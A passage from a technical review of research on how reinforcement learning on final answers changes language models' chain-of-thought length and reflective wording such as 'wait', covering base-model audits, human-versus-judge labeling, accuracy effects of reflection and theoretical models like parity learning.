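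Zeng and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model with the larger of their two penalty weights. A penalty of that strength evidently does not prevent long CoT from developing, since Mistral-Small-24B had the same weight and its reasoning changed more than that of any other model in the comparison. DAPO omitted the penalty, but it also used about twice as many problems and a response limit more than twice as high, either of which could have mattered more.

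The spread was even larger for Qwen3-4B. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained the base model in several ways, some with mathematics problems and an answer checker, others with everyday chat requests and a reward model (a model trained to predict which responses people prefer). After 60 iterations, the median response to 500 MATH problems ranged from 433 to 557 tokens across runs, compared with 466 for the base model. Accuracy nevertheless rose from 71.6% to between 77.6% and 81.0%.

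Yin and colleagues also classified the errors in four of these runs. The share of responses with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to between 19.6% and 21.6%, while formatting errors were rare before and after. So the model's reasoning improved while its responses stayed about the same length, and the gain did not come only from better formatting.

In the Qwen3-4B run described earlier, on 8 GPUs, the median response became more than seven times as long. That run sampled nearly eight times as many responses as each of Yin and colleagues' runs, which sampled one response per prompt and about 61,000 in total. Its training problems were also far harder for the model, which solved few of them at the start. Yin and colleagues capped responses at 3,072 tokens, less than the median that the other run eventually reached. Their flat response lengths are therefore unsurprising for a short run on problems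 that the model could mostly solve already, and they are weak evidence of what Qwen3-4B would do with more RL compute and harder problems.

Their measurements on a set of demanding chat requests also include a real case where mean and median response length moved in opposite directions. RL on mathematics cut the mean from 1,444 to 861 tokens, while the median rose from 613 to 734. The share of responses that reached the 4,096-token limit fell from a quarter to 3%.

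### Open-ended answers

A checker can compare a number with the known solution, but it cannot easily grade a proof or a piece of advice. One way around this is to reward reasoning according to how probable it makes a reference answer. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tested several such rewards. The main one is

R = log π(a* | p, z)

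where p is the prompt, z is the chain of thought the model has just written, a* is the reference answer and π is the probability the model gives it. If the chain of thought makes the reference answer more likely, the reward goes up.

They used two models of 3 billion parameters that had already gone through instruction tuning (fine-tuning to follow users' requests), so this was not zero RL. The table gives the average length of the chain of thought in tokens, before and after training:

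| Task and reward | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, correct answer | 327 → 321 | 222 → 452 |
| MATH, log-probability | 327 → 299 | 222 → 381 |
| Proofs, log-probability | 474 → 9 | 226 → 5 |
| General instructions, log-probability | 134 → 14 | 84 → 17 |

The first row is one of the cleanest comparisons of two starting models, because the models are about the same size and Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained them on the same problems with the same reward and algorithm. Llama's accuracy rose from 17% to 43% and Qwen's from 21% to 56%. Qwen's reasoning doubled in length, but Llama's stayed the same length. On a second, harder set of mathematics problems, Qwen's reasoning again doubled in length, while Llama's got about a sixth shorter.

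On proofs and general instructions, both models almost stopped reasoning. The counts include about 5 tokens of formatting, so on proofs Qwen wrote nothing before its answer. The likelihood of the reference answers still improved, but only as much as with ordinary SFT on those answers, without a chain of thought.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues have a partial explanation. Before training, the models tended to give the reference answer a lower probability after a long chain of thought than after a short one. RL on log-probability therefore shortens the reasoning at first. This happened on mathematics too, but there the length later recovered, presumably because the models need the reasoning. Models trained to answer MATH problems directly got only 14% and 18% right. A proof, however, is itself a long piece of reasoning, so the model can do much of its reasoning while writing it. Kwiatkowski and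 colleagues similarly suggest that a long answer leaves room for computation inside the model that a short one does not.

When the reward was a proof's probability instead of its log-probability, the reasoning on proofs stayed at full length, but only because the models learned nothing. Llama's average log-probability per token on the proofs was about −1.29. At that average, a 200-token proof has a total log-probability of about −257, or a probability of roughly 10⁻¹¹². Every chain of thought earns a reward of practically zero, so RL has no differences in reward to learn from.

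The proof runs had no KL penalty and used groups of 4 responses, whereas the mathematics runs in the table had a small penalty and groups of 32. Adding a stronger KL penalty, or a penalty for short reasoning, kept the chains of thought long but made the answers worse. More RL might change the outcome. Kwiatkowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which training with a related reward beat SFT on long answers, after about ten times as much training with larger batches. They do not say whether the models in that work reasoned at length.

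Response length also depends on the reward when the chain of thought and the answer are not separate. On the chat requests in another benchmark, the base model in Yin and colleagues' experiments wrote a median of 668 tokens. RL with answer checkers lowered the median to between 434 and 440, and RL on chat requests with the reward model raised it to 729. Most of that text is the answer itself, so the increase is not evidence of longer reasoning.

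### Questions about images and sound

In *DeepSeek-R1* and the work that followed it, long reasoning developed mainly on mathematics and code. Questions about what a picture shows, however, may need little reasoning once the model has perceived the picture correctly.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that takes images and text, on questions about how many objects there are, where they stand in relation to each other and which is closer to the camera. The base model's responses first got shorter, as it stopped writing stray HTML code, and then got steadily longer. Accuracy on a separate benchmark rose from 31% to 59%. In a sample response, the model writes "But wait!" and reconsiders where a bed is, but the paper gives no count of how often this happened.

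By contrast, the instruction-tuned version of the same model quickly began giving short responses and continued to do so. When asked whether a box or a desk is closer to the camera, it wrote that it would measure the distance to each object, and then answered "box". Zhou and colleagues describe such reasoning as trivial. They also list three other open projects that started from instruction-tuned Qwen2-VL models, and responses shortened in at least two of them.

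Yet the instruction-tuned model ended up more accurate, rising from 56% to 66%. Much of the base model's larger gain probably came from learning to give an answer at all. It began at 0.16% on questions about depth, where choosing at random between two objects would give about 50%, so it must have been failing to answer in a usable form.

Another experiment suggests that this task rewards perception more than reasoning. Zhou and colleagues froze the language part of the instruction-tuned model and trained only the part that processes images. Accuracy still rose to about 65%, and the responses were again short. If better perception is enough to earn the reward, RL is unlikely to favor longer text. The 700-token limit would have ruled out very long reasoning in any case.

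Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, note that some audio questions can be answered by listening alone, and that extra reasoning on these wastes computation and may lead the model to invent sounds. Plain GRPO raised their 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 65.2% to 75.2% on a benchmark of speech, music and other sounds. Rewarding answers therefore works for audio, but the accuracy gain does not show whether the reasoning got longer.

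They then added a reward for reasoning that met a list of criteria. This favored longer responses, which can satisfy more criteria, so they subtracted a penalty proportional to length. Accuracy was highest with a moderate penalty and fell when they made it stronger. Some reasoning therefore seems to help on these questions, but the useful amount is limited.

### Family, size and pretraining data

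These comparisons establish that the starting model and the task both affect whether reasoning gets longer, but they give much less evidence about which property of the starting model matters. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, the Mistral model with 24 billion parameters learned to check its work and the one with 7 billion did not, but the two differ in more than size. The larger model is more than a year newer, and Mistral had surely changed its pretraining data in the meantime. Zeng and colleagues also trained it on harder problems, with a different prompt and a stronger KL penalty.

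The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models come closer to isolating the effect of size, because one developer released them together as a series. The behavior of the smallest models changed the most during RL, while the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters already had the habits that RL might have taught them. This suggests that larger models may learn more of these habits in pretraining, leaving less for RL to add. It does not support the idea that long reasoning emerges during RL once a model is large enough.

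Pretraining data is the most popular explanation for the remaining differences, but so far the least constrained by evidence. Zeng and colleagues attribute the early checking in Qwen2.5 models to the large amount of synthetic text in their pretraining. Yeo and colleagues attribute the lack of long CoT in Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the many short solutions in its pretraining. Both may be right, but pretraining data can be used to explain either result after the fact, so the explanation needs an independent test. Alibaba has not released the data, so outside researchers cannot check what it contains.

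DeepSeek did not publish its training data or full settings, so groups replicating R1 had to choose their own. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these replications, describes a variety of training sets and many small modifications to PPO and GRPO. When two groups report different length curves for the same base model, any of these choices could explain the difference.

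The Qwen2-VL-2B experiments avoid part of this problem. The base model and the instruction-tuned version have the same size and pretraining, so their opposite length curves must come from the tuning or from differences in how Zhou and colleagues prompted and trained them. *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports a similar comparison, in which Mistral-Small-24B's responses contained less checking after RL if Zeng and colleagues had first fine-tuned the model on short solutions.

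## Audits of released models: where reflective wording comes from and whether it helps

Outside researchers cannot inspect Alibaba's pretraining data, but they can download its base models and sample thousands of responses. A few developers also release checkpoints from the middle of pretraining and RL. With these models and checkpoints, researchers can check whether a model's responses contained reflection before RL and when words such as "wait" began to appear. They can also check whether responses that contain reflection are more often correct.

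### Reflection in base models

DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that became DeepSeek-R1-Zero, already produced reflective wording before RL. In the March 2025 preprint *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues gave it 500 MATH problems with the prompt DeepSeek had used. One response contains the stage direction "awkward silence", followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Another contains "Aha!" when the model finds an identity it can use.

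Earlier doubts about the "aha moment" were based on Qwen2.5 models, whose pretraining included question-and-answer text from chat models. DeepSeek-V3-Base is a better test because it behaved the most like a plain text predictor among the models Liu and colleagues compared. It was the least likely to answer a question when given no prompt template. DeepSeek acknowledges that the model's pretraining data included some reasoning text, so the reflection may still be a kind of imitation.

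Liu and colleagues searched responses for 15 phrases, such as "recheck" and "think again", leaving out "wait" because it produced too many false alarms. They also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the responses. They combined the two methods because each makes errors that the other can catch. For example, the phrase search mistakenly counted "check again" in a response that only tried one value of k after another, and GPT-4o-mini mistakenly labeled a routine step from 496 to the next smaller multiple of 4 as reflection.

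The audit counted a question as showing reflection if at least one of its eight responses did, which can make reflection look common even when few responses contain it. If each response had an independent 5% chance of containing reflection, about 34% of questions would count. The audit therefore shows that the base model sometimes reflects, which is compatible with DeepSeek's finding that "wait" was nearly absent early in RL.

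The wording varied by model family. Qwen2.5 models favored phrases like "double-check" and "re-evaluate", Llama models often wrote "think again", and the DeepSeek models never wrote "re-evaluate". Liu and colleagues suspect that the families learned these phrases from different pretraining data.

To find where reflective wording might come from, Yeo and colleagues asked GPT-4o for phrases typical of an "aha moment" and searched for similar passages in OpenWebMath, a public collection of mathematical web pages that developers often use in pretraining. Many of the matches came from discussion forums, where people propose approaches and challenge and correct each other's steps. A model that learns to continue such a thread has to write every participant's part itself, which produces text much like long CoT.

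Forum threads are a plausible origin, but the search of OpenWebMath doesn't show that any model learned reflection from them. Forums make up a good part of the dataset, so many matches would come from them anyway, as Yeo and colleagues point out. Testing the idea would require pretraining one model with the forum threads and another without them.

Work on the models' internal states also suggests that the ability to reflect precedes RL. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made pretrained models reflect more or less by shifting their activations along a particular direction.

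### Self-correction along a pretraining run

If base models can already correct themselves, the ability must develop at some point in pretraining. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Shah, Rushton and colleagues at Essential AI looked for that point in OLMo-2, the predecessor of OLMo 3. They tested 40 checkpoints of models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

At each checkpoint they gave the model a problem together with a faulty chain of thought, and tested whether it could still reach the correct answer. The faulty reasoning came from two places:

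- in *situational reflection*, stronger models had written it with deliberate errors;
- in *self-reflection*, it came from the tested model's own earlier wrong responses.

The problems cover six datasets in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. Self-correction appeared early and improved steadily as pretraining compute grew, without any SFT or RL. The 7-billion-parameter model showed some self-correction on all six self-reflection tasks after training on 4 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, that training took 1.7 × 10²³ operations, a thousand times what Yeo and colleagues used for their largest SFT run.

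This is the most direct evidence that pretraining compute contributes to reflection, because the checkpoints of one model differ only in how long it had trained. It has two limitations. First, a model also gets better at solving problems from scratch during pretraining, so it may reach the right answer whatever chain of thought it is given. Shah and colleagues therefore also recorded whether the responses reflected explicitly. Second, the model is given an error to correct, so the test cannot measure how often it would recheck its own work unprompted.

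OLMo-2 seldom uses the usual reflective wording. Kou and colleagues found that the finished 7-billion-parameter base model wrote "wait" 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens. After supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, it stopped writing the word, while its accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 4.1% to 37.5%.

### Where "wait" comes from

In October 2026 Kou and colleagues published the broadest audit of this kind, which covers 120 models. They counted a model as writing "wait" if it did so at least 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens, or once in 20,000 tokens, and grouped the models by how developers had trained them:

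| Training | Models that write "wait" | Median rate per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero RL from a base model without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on long CoT, base model without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training, base model already uses the word | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| RL, starting model already uses the word | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

In the 18 zero-RL runs, accuracy on MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 points. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8% to 91.4%. Part of that gain comes from prompting, since its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 35.8% and 50.4% when Kou and colleagues used other prompts. Even measured from 50.4%, the model gained 41 points, though it wrote "wait" only 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens.

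The count is also relevant to the dispute over DAPO. The DAPO paper illustrated the emergence of reflection with a response containing "wait a moment", but the released model wrote "wait" less than once per 100,000 tokens in Kou and colleagues' samples, so the published response was an isolated case. The model may still have checked its work using other words.

Kou and colleagues counted a released model only if it reached at least half of its published accuracy in their tests and finished most of its responses. This excluded several of Zeng and colleagues' models, including DeepSeek-Math-7B. Dropping the rule only changes the result slightly, to 22 of 23 runs. A more serious limitation is that the 18 runs started from only nine base models, all from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families and none larger than 32 billion parameters, so longer RL on a much larger model might still introduce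 the word.

The one exception came from General-Reasoner, which applied zero RL to questions from many subjects. Its base model, Qwen3-4B, wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After RL the rate was 0.29 per 1,000 tokens, more than a hundred times higher but still less than a tenth of the typical rate after fine-tuning on long CoT. Most uses were real corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here."

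Kou and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-4B had already learned the word in pretraining, which included a stage rich in reasoning and synthetic data, and that RL brought it out. Their zero-RL run on the same base model gives this some support, as the rate rose from 0.02 to 0.08 by step 100, then fell to 0.03 by step 400. The General-Reasoner recipe also left the word rare in the larger Qwen3-14B, at 0.04 per 1,000 tokens. The exception therefore seems to depend on the combination of base model and recipe, but with so few runs it could be chance.

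OLMo 3 gives the clearest history, because its developers released checkpoints from every stage:

| Stage of the 7-billion-parameter model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | Accuracy on 500 MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, last checkpoint tested | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| After mid-training | 4.03 | 35.7% |
| Finished base model | 4.94 | 51.2% |
| After zero RL | 12.4 | 84.9% |

The hundredfold rise came during mid-training, when the developers added long CoT to the data. This is strong circumstantial evidence that the model learned the word by imitation, although it links the change only to a stage of training, not to particular documents. A panel of human readers judged 15 of 27 sampled uses after mid-training to be reflective, compared with 2 of 27 before it, so many of the later uses still had nothing to do with reconsidering a step.

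RL increased the use of "wait" in a model that already used it, to a peak of 17.0 per 1,000 tokens at step 1,900. On one problem that the model solved both before and after RL, "wait" went from 10 uses to 36 in responses of similar length. The base model wrote "Wait, is that correct?", while the final model also wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1." At a lower sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens less random, the final model used "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and 29% of its responses hit the length limit. Many of those responses probably got stuck in a loop.

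This growth depends on the RL recipe. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, which also learned "wait" before RL, went from 4.95 to 6.62 uses per 1,000 tokens during zero RL. But when Kou and colleagues trained the OLMo 3 base model with their own version of GRPO and no KL penalty, the rate after 400 steps was 0.81 times the starting rate, compared with 1.58 times in the developers' run at the same step. In a separate experiment, their recipe removed a "wait" habit that they had deliberately taught a model. So RL on final answers does not always make the word more common, and a rising count reflects the recipe and the starting model as much as the amount of RL compute.

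### What the word signals

A higher rate of "wait" could mean that the model catches more of its errors, or only that it interrupts itself more often. Kou and colleagues tested this on OLMo 3 with pairs of partial solutions. In each pair, one solution had only correct steps and the other was identical except for one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both and recorded whether "wait" appeared within two sentences.

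| | Base model | After zero RL |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" after an error (hits) | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "Wait" after correct steps (false alarms) | 19.9% | 25.4% |

To separate the two explanations, they used a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A word unrelated to errors would have a d′ of 0. For "wait", d′ rose from 0.77 to 1.29, so the word distinguished errors from correct steps better after RL than before. A second measure, the criterion, is minus the average of the same two z values, and it falls when the model writes the word more readily. It fell from 0.46 to 0.01, so the model also wrote "wait" more readily after RL, and both explanations are partly right.

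The improvement makes little difference to someone reading the model's reasoning. If one step in twenty contains an error, these rates imply that about 11% of the base model's uses of "wait" would follow an error, and about 13% after RL. The word is therefore poor evidence of an error, though it is still useful to the model if a quick check takes little compute. The test also covers only planted arithmetic errors, which may be easier to notice than a mistaken approach.

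### When a judge model and human readers disagree

A language model that labels behavior can catch checks that a word count misses, but only if its labels are accurate. Kou and colleagues tested two such judges against a panel of ten people with PhD-level training. The panel labeled 60 sentences from OLMo 3 before and late in RL, without knowing which came from which, according to whether each one revised an earlier step. After weighting to correct for how they had chosen the sentences, the shares were:

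| Reader | Before RL | Late in RL |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

By the human labels, revision became much more common. By the labels from Qwen2.5-7B, Kou and colleagues' main judge, it became half as common, because Qwen labeled far too many of the base model's sentences as revisions. Qwen still agreed with the human panel on individual sentences nearly as well as the other judge did (0.64 against 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A judge can pass an ordinary accuracy check and still get the trend wrong if its errors are more common at one end of training than at the other.

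The sample is small, and the uncertainty interval for the panel's late figure is 4% to 36%. The result still matters for Mistral-Small-24B, where GPT-4o's labels showed checking and backtracking rising from almost none of the responses to about half. Kou and colleagues sampled 1.5 million tokens from the trained model and found "wait" 7 times. The few real uses were all "But wait!" after the model had given its final answer, and the rest were in garbled text.

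These findings can both be correct. A model can check its work without using reflective wording, as Mistral-Small-24B did when it caught its own mistake in Zeng and colleagues' example, so some of the rise must be real. The size of the rise is less certain because Zeng and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to look for beneficial behaviors. GPT-4o may also make different errors on responses from before and after Mistral's training, even though it is a stronger model than either judge in the audit. Human labels for a few hundred of Mistral's responses from each end of the training run would settle how much of the rise is real.

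### Reflective responses and accuracy

To test whether reflection helps, Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses that contained reflection with those that didn't. They took the questions on which the model had reflected at least once in eight attempts and sampled 100 responses to each. On nearly half of these questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate than the others.

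Comparing responses to the same question removes one source of bias, since models reflect more on hard problems. But the result is roughly what we would expect if reflection made no difference, and it is also compatible with a modest benefit, because "no more accurate" presumably includes ties on questions where both groups were always right. Liu and colleagues add that reflection might help during training by leading the model to explore more approaches, even if it adds little afterwards.

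d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, ran a much larger comparison, with more than a million responses from checkpoints of three models that they trained with GRPO. GPT-4o labeled responses in which the model abandoned one strategy for another partway through. Only 6.3% of responses contained such a shift, and shifts didn't become more common during training. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, responses with a shift were correct 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the rest.

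That contrast is misleading, because it pools three tasks of very different difficulty. More than four fifths of the responses with a shift came from Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle that the model almost never solved with or without one. The figures for each task are more informative:

| Model and task | Correct without a shift | Correct with a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH problems | 32.7% | 14.4% |
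| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH problems | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH problems | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, cryptic crosswords | 9.6% | 20.1% |

On mathematics, changing course was still associated with lower accuracy. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro controlled for the problem being answered, the gap for the smallest model shrank from 18 points to about 8. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing course does harm, because a model has more reason to abandon a strategy that is failing, and those attempts would have done worse than average anyway. On crosswords, responses that changed course were more accurate, but the difference was too uncertain to rely on after the same correction.

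These runs are also weak evidence about models that have developed long CoT. The training raised accuracy on MATH problems by only 4 to 8 points, and the labeling procedure ignored any shift not marked by a cue word. The paper does test DeepSeek-R1, but reports only about 53% accuracy on MATH problems, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero had reached about 90% on the hardest level alone. Something in the test probably kept DeepSeek-R1 from reasoning normally. The paper also gives two incompatible figures for how often DeepSeek-R1 changed course, one near 5% and the other at most 0.25%.

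### Checking after a first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) checked whether later reasoning within a response improves on its first answer, using eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. A language model marked each place where an answer appeared, and human readers agreed with 94% of a sample of these marks. Kang and colleagues called everything after the first answer "reflection".

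More than 90% of these reflections confirmed the answer the model already had, and in most of the models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used between 17% and 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. The models also returned to their answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones.

The gains look more substantial relative to the number of errors there were to fix. On 500 MATH problems, reflection raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 92.2% to 97.4%, which eliminated two thirds of its wrong answers. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, reflection added 3.4 to 8.6 points in all eight models. On AIME 2024, it added at most about 2 points and lowered accuracy by a point in one model. Confirming a right answer can't raise accuracy, and we should expect a large share of confirmations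 from any model that is usually right the first time.

The definition also leaves out much of what researchers mean by reflection. A later version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 9,232 tokens on AIME 2024 problems before giving its first answer, and 3,450 after it. Any false start or correction before that answer counts as part of the "first try". Kang and colleagues show that going back over a finished answer has limited value, but their finding doesn't cover backtracking before the first answer.

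### Adding, removing and training on reflection

Experiments that change the amount of reflection avoid the problem that models reflect more when they are likely to get a problem wrong. Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, which cut the number of tokens by 30% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. This loss of 3.8 points is close to the 3.5 points that reflection had appeared to add, so reflection does improve accuracy. When they let the model continue to a third answer on problems where a small classifier predicted that reflection would help, the loss fell to 2.9 points and the model still used about a quarter fewer tokens.

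Adding reflection can help too. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had Qwen2.5-1.5B answer each problem, then prompted it again with a message that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on MATH problems rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The gain was larger on problems where the model had been uncertain, as measured by how evenly it spread probability over possible next tokens. On crosswords, accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point.

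The details suggest that reconsidering wouldn't help every model. The second attempt corrected about 23% of the wrong answers but also made about 23% of the right ones wrong. Accuracy rose only because the model started with more wrong answers than right ones. At the same rates, a model that was right 80% of the time would drop to about 66%. To benefit, a stronger model would have to be better at telling which of its answers need another look. The experiment also didn't test a follow-up message without the instruction to reconsider, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempt itself.

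Removing reflective words gave mixed results in two 2025 experiments cited by Kou and colleagues. Qian and colleagues found that suppressing these words lowered accuracy, while Wang and colleagues found that it did little harm to RL-trained models. A model that can't write "wait" may still check its work in other words, so a small loss doesn't prove that the checking was useless.

Reflection may help a model more as training material than while it is answering a question. Kang and colleagues took correct long responses that stated the answer at least seven times and made six versions of each, cut off after the first through sixth answers. They then fine-tuned two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on each version, using 28 million tokens each time. Models trained on the longest version were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest, although the longest version covered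 half as many problems. Almost all of the gain, 3.75 points, came from better first answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checks show a model several ways to solve the same problem.

Training on responses in which the model corrects a wrong answer helped no more than training on other responses. When Kang and colleagues varied the share of such responses in the training data from 0% to 100%, accuracy changed by less than 2 points with no consistent direction, and the trained models became no better at fixing their own wrong answers.

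RL on final answers had a similar effect in the two released models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after it. In the 7-billion-parameter model, RL raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points and the contribution of later reflection by 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3. Both models had already learned long CoT through SFT, so they already checked their work, and RL made checking less necessary once they had an answer. This method cannot show whether they also became better at catching errors before reaching that answer.

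## Theory: why rewarding only the answer can lengthen the reasoning

Rewarding only correct final answers can lengthen a model's responses, even though the reward doesn't depend on length or checking. This can happen if the model's longer attempts are more often right, because RL then reinforces them more often. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 develop this idea mathematically, mostly on tasks much simpler than competition problems.

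### A worked example

Suppose a base model writes long solutions to a set of problems 5% of the time and short ones 95% of the time. The long solutions are correct 90% of the time and the short ones 20%. Out of 1,000 responses, 45 of the 50 long ones and 190 of the 950 short ones are correct. A developer keeps only these 235 correct responses and retrains the model until it writes long and short solutions in the same proportions. The model now writes long solutions 45/235 of the time, or about 19%.

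The table repeats this four times, assuming that short solutions have 500 tokens and long ones 4,000:

| Round | Long solutions | Accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 24% | 675 |
| 1 | 19% | 33% | 1,170 |
| 2 | 52% | 56% | 2,310 |
| 3 | 83% | 78% | 3,400 |
| 4 | 96% | 87% | 3,850 |

Each round multiplies the odds of a long solution by 4.5, the ratio of the success rate of long solutions (0.9) to that of short ones (0.2). Accuracy rises from 24% to 87% because long solutions become more common, even though the model gets no better at either kind. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), an early RL algorithm, works this way. GRPO also makes wrong responses less probable, which in this example mostly reduces the probability of short solutions because they fail more often.

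The growth depends on the numbers, and three changes to them prevent it.

If the model writes a long solution only once in a million responses, a round of 8,192 responses, the size of one of Zeng and colleagues' batches, has a 0.8% chance of containing one. With unlimited samples, the share of long solutions would still reach 77% after ten rounds, but with batches of this size, almost every round would retrain the model on short solutions alone.

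A limit on response length can also reverse the trend. If it cuts off 85% of long solutions, only 13.5% of all long solutions earn a reward, compared with 20% of short ones. The long share then falls from 5% to about 1% in four rounds. With these success rates, the trend reverses whenever the limit cuts off more than 78% of long solutions.

Finally, the problems may be too easy. If short solutions are also correct 90% of the time, the share of long solutions stays at 5%. If every response is correct, RL changes nothing. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports this outcome for a small transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) that had reached perfect accuracy at combining permutations.

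### Learning parity from rare long demonstrations

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, proved that responses lengthen in this way on one task. The model sees d bits, each +1 or −1, and must give their product, called the parity. A short demonstration gives only the parity, while a long one also gives the running product after each bit, which for +1, −1, −1, −1 is +1, −1, +1, −1. Each step of a long demonstration is easy to learn, but researchers believe that learning to give the parity of many bits in one step takes exponentially many examples.

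In one experiment, small transformers trained from scratch on 50-bit problems, with long demonstrations making up a quarter of the data. After millions of examples, the models wrote a long, correct solution a quarter of the time and otherwise guessed, for an overall accuracy of 62.5%. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, they gave short answers and did no better than chance. RL that rewarded only the final answer then quickly raised greedy accuracy to 100%, and responses grew from 1 token to 50.

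Greedy decoding fails when p, the share of long demonstrations, is below one third. Because the model can't compute the parity directly, its best guess for the first token is the first bit, which is always right in a long demonstration and right half the time in a short one. After that token, the probability of continuing is 2p/(1 + p) and the probability of stopping is (1 − p)/(1 + p), so greedy decoding continues only if p is above 1/3.

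Long solutions are always correct here and short ones are correct half the time, so each round of STaR doubles the odds of a long solution. A model that initially writes long solutions 25% of the time passes the threshold in one round, and one that starts at 1% needs six. Tsilivis and colleagues proved this for a simplified model built from linear predictors. They also proved that pretraining followed by RL learns parity in a number of updates that grows only polynomially with d, provided long demonstrations aren't exponentially rare.

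The proof requires a reward that checks every intermediate step of a long solution, not just the answer. The experiments with transformers used both this reward and one that checks only the answer, and both usually worked. The setup also assumes that the pretraining data contain complete and correct long solutions, so the model never has to invent one.

A small transformer has enough capacity to compute parity without intermediate steps, so the responses lengthen because long solutions are easier to learn. The usual explanation is instead that hard problems need more computation than a model can do in one step.

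RL worked only if pretraining had taught the model to carry out the long solutions. When Tsilivis and colleagues started RL from an early checkpoint, responses could lengthen without the model learning parity. In a second experiment, on multiplying seven-digit numbers, only 10% of the examples showed the working. Pretraining did not teach the procedure in any of three runs, even after 38 GPU-hours, and RL could not make up for it.

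Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on grade-school problems, including the chain of thought in only 5% of the examples. RL quickly raised the model's accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned with the chain of thought in every example. Its responses then kept getting longer and stopped resembling the fine-tuning examples. They suggest that by then the model was drawing on its original pretraining, which their theory does not cover.

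### Why easy problems matter

In the parity experiments, the model had seen demonstrations of the long procedure. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) asked when RL can find a step-by-step procedure from a much weaker start. Their model sees the links of two separate chains in arbitrary order and a starting point on one of them, and has to name the last point on that chain. They proved that, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, a transformer of fixed depth cannot always do this in a single step. Initially, their model is only slightly more likely to move forward along a chain than backward.

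RL succeeds if enough training problems start near the end of a chain. Training time then grows at most quadratically with the chain's length, and the learned procedure works from any starting point. If every problem starts far from the end, the model stays essentially unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with the chain's length.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of staying on course at each step, and a 50% chance of answering correctly if it slips at any point. Raising the per-step chance to 91% increases accuracy by 1.2 percentage points when the model starts 3 steps from the end, but by only 0.003 points when it starts 100 steps away. The same improvement therefore barely changes the average reward on the distant problems.

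To test this in a real language model, Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations and measured its accuracy on the most complex ones. Training on only the most complex problems gave 52.9% accuracy, while training on a mixture of all 15 complexity levels gave 96.2%. A mixture of the first 10 levels gave 91.6%, even though it contained no problems at the tested level. Training on only very simple problems also failed. An accuracy of 52.9% is well above the total failure in the theorem, but training had stopped making progress, so more RL on the same problems would probably not have helped.

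The theory explains how RL can teach a model the steps a problem requires, but not why a model would learn to backtrack. In the chain task, a model that wanders back and forth until it reaches the right end earns the same reward as one that goes straight there, yet models trained with RL learned the direct route. In a version of the equation task with a single chain of dependencies, 98 of 100 correct solutions from the trained Qwen model also followed the direct procedure.

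### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

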